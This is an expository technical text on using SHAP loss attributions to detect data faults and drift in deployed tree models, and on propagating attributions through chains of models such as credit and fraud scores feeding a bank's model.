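A fault that affects few cases can be hard to detect from the total loss. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 procedures a month, 20 of them in one operating room. A fault in the data for that room raises the loss by 1 in each of the 20 procedures, so the average loss over all procedures rises by 0.02. If the loss has a standard deviation of 2 across procedures, the monthly average has a standard error of about 0.063. The rise is about a third of that, too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation.

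If the whole rise goes to the room feature, its average attribution also rises by 0.02, but this average varies much less than the average loss. The attribution is close to zero for the 980 procedures in other rooms. Suppose that for the other 20 it averages −0.5 before the fault and +0.5 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The monthly average then has a standard error of about 0.003, so the rise is more than six times the standard error.

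### Three faults in a hospital model

*Explainable AI for Trees* tested this method on data from 147,000 procedures performed at two large hospitals from June 2012 to May 2016. A gradient-boosted model predicted how long each patient would spend in the operating room, which hospitals need to know to schedule surgery. It used 2,185 features available before the operation, including diagnosis codes, procedure types, locations and words from free-text notes. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and simulated a deployment by running it on the next three.

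They first plotted the squared error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. It rose at the end of the training period, as expected, and then had short spikes that were hard to tell from random variation. The plots for individual features showed three problems.

The researchers introduced the first problem deliberately. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a coding mistake. The swap was not visible in the total loss, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of all procedures, but the average loss attribution for room 6 changed from negative to positive at the swap.

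The second was a real fault that nobody had noticed when cleaning the data. The attributions for general anesthesia spiked soon after deployment began. The researchers traced the spike to one hospital, where the anesthesia type was blank for some procedures. The records system normally filled in "general anesthesia" when staff completed a note about inducing it, but a configuration fault had temporarily stopped this.

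The third was a change in medical practice. One feature recorded whether the patient was having an ablation, a procedure that scars heart tissue, to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The feature reduced the model's error during training and early deployment, but it gradually became less useful and by the end was increasing the error.

The hospital's procedures had become faster for several reasons. Doctors had begun using a cryoballoon catheter, which freezes tissue and takes less time than burning it point by point. The catheters that burn tissue now had sensors that measured how firmly they touched the heart wall, and specialised technologists had shortened the preparation. The average duration of these ablations fell during 2014, but the model had learned from the longer procedures of 2012 and 2013.

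To test the trend, the researchers compared the ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the deployment with those among the last 60,000. A t-test gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. They tested this feature after seeing its plot, and with 2,185 features to choose from, some would show a trend by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 2,185 to correct for this still gives about 10⁻¹⁵, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

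*Explainable AI for Trees* argues that monitoring input statistics would miss a swap between two rooms that the hospital used equally often. This monitoring would also miss the ablation drift if the hospital kept treating the same number and kinds of patients, because only the durations changed. It would probably have caught the anesthesia fault, since counting blank fields at each hospital would have been enough.

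Loss attributions can also show when a feature is most useful. In the same model, the time of day reduced the error most just after 7:30 and 8:30 a.m., when the hospitals scheduled long elective operations. If the hospitals changed that timetable, the time-of-day feature would be worth monitoring.

### A unit error in a health survey

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with NHANES, the US health survey, which publishes its data in two-year cycles. They trained a gradient-boosted model on the five cycles from 1999 to 2008 to predict mortality, and tested it on the three from 2009 to 2014. In the last two test cycles, they converted weight from kilograms to pounds, so the model received 176 instead of 80 for a person weighing 80 kg.

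The error barely affected the overall accuracy. According to the preprint by Chen and colleagues, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.868 with the correct weights and 0.860 with the wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

The researchers plotted each person's attribution for weight against the recorded weight. The prediction attributions in the affected cycles had much the same shape as in training, and the error would have been hard to spot without different colours for the cycles. The loss attributions showed the error clearly for people who had died. Many with falsely high weights had a loss attribution for weight larger than the model's expected loss. For survivors, the plot showed no clear sign of the error.

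The outcomes differ because the model treats a higher weight as protective, so the error makes it more confident that a person will survive. Suppose the error lowers someone's log-odds of death from −2 to −3. The log loss rises by 0.922 if the person dies, but falls by 0.078 if the person survives. If the true risk is 12%, deaths add 0.110 to the average loss and survivors subtract 0.069, which cancels more than half of the increase in a plot that combines them. Plotting the two outcomes separately avoids this and prevents a change in the death rate from looking like a change in the feature.

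Checking the inputs would have found this fault more easily, because the average weight more than doubled. The loss attributions also show whose predictions the fault made worse, and by how much.

Chen and colleagues also found a problem they had not planted. The model's loss was much higher on the test cycles than on the training cycles, and so were the loss attributions for blood lead, although its prediction attributions looked similar. To check this, they took the ten people with the largest loss attributions for blood lead in each set and replaced their blood lead with the background average. The results indicated that blood lead was increasing the loss more in the test set. They conclude that a shift in blood lead helps explain the higher loss.

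Overfitting could produce the same pattern even if blood lead had not changed since 2008. Comparing people in the test cycles with people from 1999 to 2008 who were left out of training would distinguish the two explanations. The check on ten people doesn't make this comparison, and it uses only the most extreme cases.

### The ablation test

An ablation test replaces features with average values, one at a time, and measures how the model's output changes. Chen and colleagues used one to check whether loss attributions identify the features that matter for accuracy. They ran it on 1,000 people from the training set and chose the order of replacement separately for each person.

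| Features replaced first | Effect on the average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Largest positive prediction attributions | Rises |
| Largest negative prediction attributions | Rises |
| Most negative loss attributions | Rises far more |
| Most positive loss attributions | Falls |

Correct loss attributions should produce this pattern, because replacing features that helped a prediction makes it worse and replacing features that hurt it makes it better. However, the comparison with prediction attributions is uneven because the loss attributions use each person's true outcome. This also means the method can't be used to improve predictions for new people, whose outcomes are still unknown.

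The test also compared the rescale rule with three methods that work for any model: IME, Kernel SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around each case. The rescale rule gave the best results when the test replaced features that had negative loss attributions, and competitive results for features that had positive ones. It was also about 100 times as fast, which matters in monitoring because the user has to explain every new case instead of a few interesting ones.

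### Finding the feature at fault

A fault in one feature also changes the loss attributions of the others. For squared loss, this happens because the rescale factor depends on the whole prediction and multiplies every feature's attribution. *Explainable AI for Trees* is therefore too optimistic when it says that loss attributions can highlight precisely which features are affecting the loss.

Suppose a regression model predicts 0 for the background row, and features A and B normally raise the prediction to the true value of 10. A fault then makes B raise the prediction too much.

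| | A, prediction | B, prediction | A, squared loss | B, squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 6 | 4 | −60 | −40 |
| B adds 10 too much | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| B adds 20 too much | 6 | 24 | +60 | +240 |

With the smaller fault, A's loss attribution rises by 60 and B's by only 40, so the plots would wrongly suggest that A is the faulty feature. With the larger fault, B stands out clearly. The rescale rule gives the exact Shapley values for an additive model with squared loss, so it does not cause the misleading result. In both cases, only B's prediction attributions change, so they identify the faulty feature. A user who sees a loss attribution rise should therefore also check the prediction attributions and the raw data.

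The hospital's room swap stood out because it affected few procedures. Features active in many other procedures would have changed very little on average.

When features are correlated, some hybrid rows may be unrealistic, and the model's loss on those rows may have little to do with its accuracy on real patients. If a laboratory system supplies 30 related features, a fault in that system can also raise all 30 attributions slightly without making any of them stand out. Adding up the attributions of features from the same source makes such a fault easier to see.

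### False alarms

The hospital experiment is good evidence that loss attributions can reveal real faults, because the researchers did not know about two of its three problems until they saw the plots. It is little evidence of how well the method would work in daily use. The study was retrospective, so nobody had to decide at the time whether a change was worth investigating. The researchers also presented only three plots from a model with 2,185 features and did not report how many other features had suspicious changes with no fault behind them, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

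Testing 2,185 features every month at the usual 5% level would produce about 109 false alarms each time, even if nothing had changed. Raising the threshold to about 4.2 standard errors would keep the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5%, provided the averages follow a normal distribution. The fault in the earlier example, at more than six standard errors, would still trigger an alarm. Averages for rare features can be far from normal, though, so those features may need an even higher threshold. Features that no tree uses don't need to be tested.

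Loss attributions are in units of loss, so a user can also ignore changes that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

Moving averages can also mislead. With a window of 1,000 cases, neighbouring points share almost all their cases, so a few unusual procedures can produce a smooth bump that looks like a real change. Averages over separate weeks or months are easier to test.

There is little independent evidence on using loss attributions for monitoring. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) simulated concept drift (a change in the relationship between features and outcomes) for an XGBoost model with 50 features. For the four features they examined, average loss attributions gave results comparable to SAGE values, as did their own method, which measures the statistical dependence between features and outcomes without using a model.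 Someone who already has the outcomes may therefore be able to detect this kind of drift without explaining the model.

### Waiting for outcomes

Loss attributions can't be computed until the true outcome is known. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, so the hospital experiment was an easy case. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a customer has repaid, and a faulty model can make many bad decisions in that time.

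Computing loss attributions from only the outcomes known so far can be worse than waiting. Three months after a lender issues a group of one-year loans, some customers have defaulted, but none has finished repaying. If the lender includes only customers with a known outcome, every label is a default, and any feature that raises the predicted risk appears to help. The lender should wait until all the loans have reached the same age, or predict an outcome that arrives sooner, such as a missed payment within three months.

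Commercial tools can handle the record-keeping. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that stores a model's inputs and predictions with an identifier for each request. When the outcomes arrive, the user uploads them with the same identifiers, and the service matches them to the predictions and computes measures such as accuracy. It also monitors changes in prediction attributions, but it does not divide the loss among the features. No one seems to have published an account of using loss attributions to monitor a live model.

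Whenever the model changes, the user should also recompute the baseline with the new model, or a change in the model may look like a fault in the data. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) shows that attributions can lose their validity after a single update to a model.

### Monitoring without outcomes

While waiting for outcomes, a user can monitor the inputs or the prediction attributions. Neither depends on the outcome, so monitoring them can't detect a change in outcomes alone. If the hospital's ablation patients stayed the same and only their procedures became shorter, the inputs, predictions and prediction attributions would not change.

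Input tests are good at catching faults in data collection. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of a feature that changes from feet to inches, the same kind of error as in the NHANES experiment. But input tests also flag changes that don't affect the model, such as a shift in a feature it hardly uses.

Prediction attributions avoid some of these irrelevant alarms, because a feature the model ignores has an attribution of zero. A change in the distribution of these attributions is called explanation shift. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that the researchers who formalised this idea explicitly distinguished detecting a shift from predicting a loss of performance. It adds that earlier studies did not test whether the alarm comes before the model fails.

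*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also proposes a way to explain a model's uncertainty. A second model learns to predict the first model's uncertainty on each case, and its Shapley values show which features contribute most. This can suggest a cause for falling accuracy, but only if uncertainty and error rise together. The proposed test shifts the data by five standard deviations, far more than most real drift.

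In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) tested how TreeSHAP's prediction attributions respond to drift. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on several datasets and added random noise to the test data. For one dataset, a survey of consumer spending, they also used the natural change between 2017–2019 and 2020. They ranked the features by the average size of their attributions and checked whether the ranking changed.

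In 9 of the 22 tests, the top five features and their order stayed the same. Zafar and colleagues present this stability as a dangerous blind spot, but in seven of the nine, the AUC fell by less than 0.015, so there was little loss of performance to detect. The other two tests support their warning better, because the AUC fell by about 0.06 and 0.10. Zafar and colleagues suggest that TreeSHAP misses drift because it perturbs the data around each case and fits a simple model, but that describes LIME, not TreeSHAP. A more likely reason is that an average can stay the same while the attributions for individual cases change.

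Their most worrying result comes from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They added noise to age and race and measured how often a random forest flagged people who did not have the predicted outcome.

| | Before the noise | After the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positives, protected group | 37.8% | 70.4% |
| False positives, privileged group | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy, protected group | 63.9% | 59.8% |
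| Accuracy, privileged group | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, while the false-positive rate rose by 33 points in one and 26 in the other. The TreeSHAP rankings changed little, and age was not in the top five before or after. Loss attributions could have shown more if the outcomes were available, especially when averaged separately by group and outcome.

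Zafar and colleagues recommend combining TreeSHAP with three other checks and raising an alarm if any of them detects a change. The first is a classifier trained to tell new data from old. The second estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, which works only if its probabilities are well calibrated. The third trains a simple decision tree to imitate the model and looks for changes in the features the tree uses. The combined system raised an alarm in all 22 tests, but every test contained drift, so a system that always raised an alarm would have scored just as well. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test for false alarms.

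*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate for its system, which monitors retail sales forecasts with four detectors and raises an alarm when at least three agree. One detector checks the inputs. The other three look for changes in the forecast errors, which can be measured because shops quickly learn what they have sold. The system uses SHAP values only after an alarm, to look for the cause.

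It detected 98% of the changes that the researchers planted in past sales data, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The planted changes were large, such as a sudden 20% fall in demand. The dataset has more than 30,000 sales series, so if the 3% applied to each series at each check, a single check could produce about 900 false alarms.

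## Passing attributions through a chain of models

Computing a probability or a loss applies one function to the trees' output. Many systems have more steps, some of which are whole models. A hospital may calibrate a risk score, so that its probabilities match observed death rates, and then feed the result into a second model that plans home care. A bank may feed a credit score from another company into its own model. Explaining only the bank's model can show that the credit score mattered, but not why it was high or low.

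Chen and colleagues extend the rescale rule to chains of models. Their generalised rule passes attributions back from the last model to the original features.

### The recursive rule

For one background row, the rule has five steps:

1. Run the explained row and the background row through the whole chain, and store every model's output.
2. Divide the change in the final output among the last model's inputs, using interventional TreeSHAP for trees, DeepLIFT for neural networks or the exact formula for linear models.
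3. If an input is the output of an earlier model, divide its share by the change in that output. The result is a multiplier, in units of final output per unit of the earlier output.
4. Compute the earlier model's own attributions and multiply them by the multiplier. If the earlier model has several outputs, do this for each one and add up the results for each input.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every share belongs to an original feature.

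The user then averages the shares over the background rows.

In symbols, let zⱼ be an output that one model passes to the next, and let ψⱼ be its share of the change in the final output. Let φₐⱼ be the attribution of input a when the user explains zⱼ alone. Input a then receives:

ψₐ = Σⱼ φₐⱼ × ψⱼ / [ zⱼ(x) − zⱼ(b) ]

With a single output and a single transformation after it, this is the ordinary rescale rule. Adding up the shares of all the inputs gives:

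Σₐ ψₐ = Σⱼ ( Σₐ φₐⱼ ) × ψⱼ / [ zⱼ(x) − zⱼ(b) ] = Σⱼ ψⱼ

The sum in round brackets equals zⱼ(x) − zⱼ(b) by efficiency and cancels the denominator, so the total attribution is the same after every step. A feature that enters the chain at a later model keeps the same attribution as the rule is applied to the earlier models.

If zⱼ is the same for both rows, the rule sets the ratio to zero, which preserves the total only if zⱼ's share is also zero. TreeSHAP, DeepLIFT and the linear formula meet this condition because they all give an unchanged input a share of zero. The published proof assumes only efficiency, so anyone using another attribution method should also check this condition.

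The method appears as DeepSHAP in the 2021 preprint and as Generalized DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP, in the journal version. Lundberg and Lee had already used the name Deep SHAP for their neural-network method, and Sarpong and Commey still use it that way in 2026. DeepSHAP results in a paper may therefore explain a single network rather than a chain of models.

### A worked chain

Suppose the hospital adds two steps to its model. The older patient still has a score of 3 and the younger one −2, and TreeSHAP attributes 3 points of the difference to age and 2 to blood pressure. A calibration table converts the scores to risks: 10% for scores up to −1, 20% for scores above −1 and up to 1, and 60% for higher scores. A second tree then uses the risk and whether the patient lives alone to predict how many home visits the patient will need.

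| | Lives with others | Lives alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of 50% or less | 2 visits | 4 visits |
| Risk above 50% | 6 visits | 12 visits |

The older patient lives alone and the younger one doesn't, so the predictions are 12 visits for the older patient and 2 for the younger. In the second tree, the higher risk adds 4 visits if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6. Living alone adds 2 visits if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4.

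The risk rises from 0.10 to 0.60, so its multiplier is 6 / 0.5 = 12 visits per unit of risk. The score is the calibration table's only input, so it accounts for the whole 0.5 change in risk and receives 0.5 × 12 = 6 visits. The score rises by 5, so its multiplier is 6 / 5 = 1.2 visits per unit of log-odds. Age receives 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 visits and blood pressure receives 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

| Explanation in terms of | Attributions, in visits | Sum |
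| --- | --- | --- |
| The second tree's inputs | Risk 6, living alone 4 | 10 |
| The calibration table's input | Score 6, living alone 4 | 10 |
| The original features | Age 3.6, blood pressure 2.4, living alone 4 | 10 |

A calibration function with one input always passes its whole attribution back to the score, so it can't change the ratio between the attributions for age and blood pressure in a single comparison.

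The exact Shapley values for the whole chain are 3.33 visits for each of the three features, so the rule makes two errors. One is that it attributes too many visits to living alone, even though that feature enters only the second tree, which the rule explained exactly. Living alone adds 6 visits if the risk is already above 50% and 2 otherwise. The second tree treats risk as one input, which comes before living alone in half of the orders. In the full chain, the risk passes 50% only after both age and blood pressure have been added, and both come before living alone in a third of the orders.

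The other error comes from dividing the remaining 6 visits in the ratio 3 to 2. Age adds more to the score, but neither feature can raise the risk above 50% without the other, so they should receive equal shares.

### Trees later in the chain

A tree in the middle or at the end of a chain can cause much larger errors, because its output jumps at each threshold. Suppose an earlier model puts the background patient's risk at 0.499 and the explained patient's at 0.501, with age adding 0.300 and blood pressure subtracting 0.298. The second tree is the same as before, so the 0.002 rise in risk still receives 6 visits. The multiplier is 6 / 0.002 = 3,000 visits per unit of risk, which would give age 900 visits and blood pressure −894.

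These numbers add up to 6, but the second tree never predicts fewer than 2 visits or more than 12, so no exact Shapley value could exceed 10 in size. After averaging over 100 background rows, this one comparison would still contribute about 9 visits to age's attribution. The logistic function doesn't have this problem because its slope never exceeds 0.25. When a later model in the chain is a tree, it is therefore worth checking for very large multipliers before averaging.

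*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019), an early workshop version, measured the Rescale rule's error on a toy function that adds four inputs and 100 and returns zero if the total is negative. A variant of DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact values than the Rescale rule did. The test didn't include trees.

They contrast their approach with Generalized Integrated Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients and also explains mixed chains of models and losses. They object that this method can be slow or imprecise, and that it estimates a different quantity, the Aumann–Shapley value.

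### A bank and two score companies

The main demonstration of a chain by Chen and colleagues concerns consumer scores, which companies compute from personal data and sell to lenders and others. They used anonymised applications from homeowners for lines of credit secured on their homes. The outcome was whether the applicant would repay within two years. They removed one feature, an external risk estimate, because it was itself an opaque score, and divided the other 22 among three simulated institutions:

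- A fraud-score company had three features: the time since the applicant's oldest credit account opened, the time since the newest one opened, and the number opened in the past year. Its model was a boosted tree ensemble.
- A credit-score company had nine features, mostly about late payments and the number of accounts. Its model was a neural network.
- The bank had the other ten features and the two scores. Its model was another boosted tree ensemble.

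The bank's model had a test AUC of 0.681, where 0.5 is random guessing. The researchers trained both score models to predict repayment, so the "fraud" model did not detect fraud. They trained the bank's model on scores for the same applicants used to train the score models. Such scores usually look more reliable than scores for new applicants, so the bank's model may have relied too much on the scores.

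Explaining the bank's model alone showed that both scores were extremely important. Carrying the attributions back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last late payment.

In the second finding, a low number of months since a late payment unexpectedly pointed towards good repayment. The likely reason is that the dataset uses a negative code for applicants with no late payments, so the lowest values include these applicants. An applicant who received this explanation without being told what the code means could draw the wrong conclusion.

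The companies don't have to share their models. For each applicant, the exchange could work as follows:

1. Each company sends the bank its score for the applicant and for every person in the background data.
2. The bank explains its own model and returns each score's share, separately for each background person.
3. Each company divides these shares among its own features, averages them over the background and returns one number per feature.

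With 100 background people, the bank sends each company 100 shares per applicant. It can't send a single average share, because each comparison with a background person has its own multiplier. The fraud company returns three numbers and the credit company returns nine.

All three institutions must use the same background people and be able to match their records. If the fraud company compares the applicant with the wrong person but divides by the difference between the scores it used, its attributions still add up to the share it received. Checking the total would therefore not reveal that the explanation mixes comparisons with two different people.

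The researchers compared the rule with IME, Kernel SHAP and LIME by explaining predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 background rows. They replaced each applicant's five most important positive or negative features and measured the change in the prediction. The rule did about as well as the best methods, IME and Kernel SHAP, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was about ten times as fast as LIME, which did much worse. One team ran all three models, so the timings cover only computation and not the exchange of data between companies.

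### Neural networks that supply features to trees

In the image experiment, a neural network turned pictures of handwritten digits into 100 features, and a boosted tree model used those features to recognise zeros. TreeSHAP alone could rank the features, but they have no obvious meaning to a person. The generalised rule passes their attributions back to the 784 pixels.

The tree model classified 99.8% of test images correctly, although always answering "not zero" would be correct for about 90%. According to the preprint, the researchers explained five images at a time, repeated this 20 times with different images, and used 100 background images. They gave each rival method 100,000 samples.

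| Compared with | Speed of the generalised rule | Result after replacing the top 10% of pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IME | At least about ten times as fast | Similar |
| Kernel SHAP | About ten times as fast | Better |
| LIME | At least about ten times as fast | Better |

The speed advantage depends on the number of samples. With fewer, the rival methods would have run faster but given noisier results.

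The attributions also looked sensible. They highlighted the ring of the zero and its empty centre. The centre mattered because many background images had ink there.

In the 2019 workshop paper, Chen and colleagues tested a similar chain on simulated data, with a recurrent neural network supplying features to an XGBoost model. The data had 60 features in groups of three. Features in the same group were almost perfectly correlated, but only one of them affected the outcome. The researchers set every feature to its average, then restored the features in the order of importance given by each method. The model's performance recovered slightly better with the rule's ranking than with those of IME and Kernel SHAP. They suggest that sampling noise made the other two methods less accurate. The test probably favoured the rule, because the outcome was a linear function of the features and the rule is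 most accurate when a chain is close to linear.

Users don't always need to pass attributions back to the original inputs. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, 2022) describes a model that predicts problems during surgery, such as low blood oxygen in the next five minutes. For each of 15 signals, a separate neural network turns the past hour of data into 200 features, which feed a boosted tree model. Because each network takes only one signal as input, adding up TreeSHAP's attributions for its 200 features gives a total for that signal. Passing the attributions back through the network would leave this total unchanged and show only which minutes mattered.

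The intermediate attributions can be informative too. In another experiment in the preprint, five neural networks predicted mortality and a boosted tree model combined their predictions. The attributions for the combining model showed that a high prediction from one network lowered the overall prediction. Attributions to the original health measurements alone would not have shown this.

### High-stakes decisions

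Chen and colleagues advise preferring exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. They make an exception for chains of proprietary models, such as those based on credit scores, where they consider both alternatives infeasible and the generalised rule promising. But refusing someone a loan is itself a high-stakes decision, so errors here could do real harm.

Sampling is easier when one organisation controls the whole chain. *Explainable AI for phishing URL detection* explains a system in which a logistic regression combines the probabilities from four models. The paper notes that exact TreeSHAP can't explain this system in terms of the original 24 features of a web address. It instead explains the whole system approximately by sampling, and does not test the generalised rule.

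Sampling may also be possible across companies, because model-agnostic methods need only the models' outputs for hybrid rows, although Chen and colleagues say they need access to every model. In the credit example, the fraud company's three features give 8 hybrids for each background person, and the credit company's nine features give 512. With 100 background people, the companies would have to supply 52,000 scores per applicant. The bank could then use a sampling method on the whole chain without seeing either model.

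The companies might refuse, because so many scores would reveal much more about how their models work than a few attributions would. A regulator or an independent auditor could instead collect the scores for a small sample of applicants and measure how far the rule's attributions are from the exact values.
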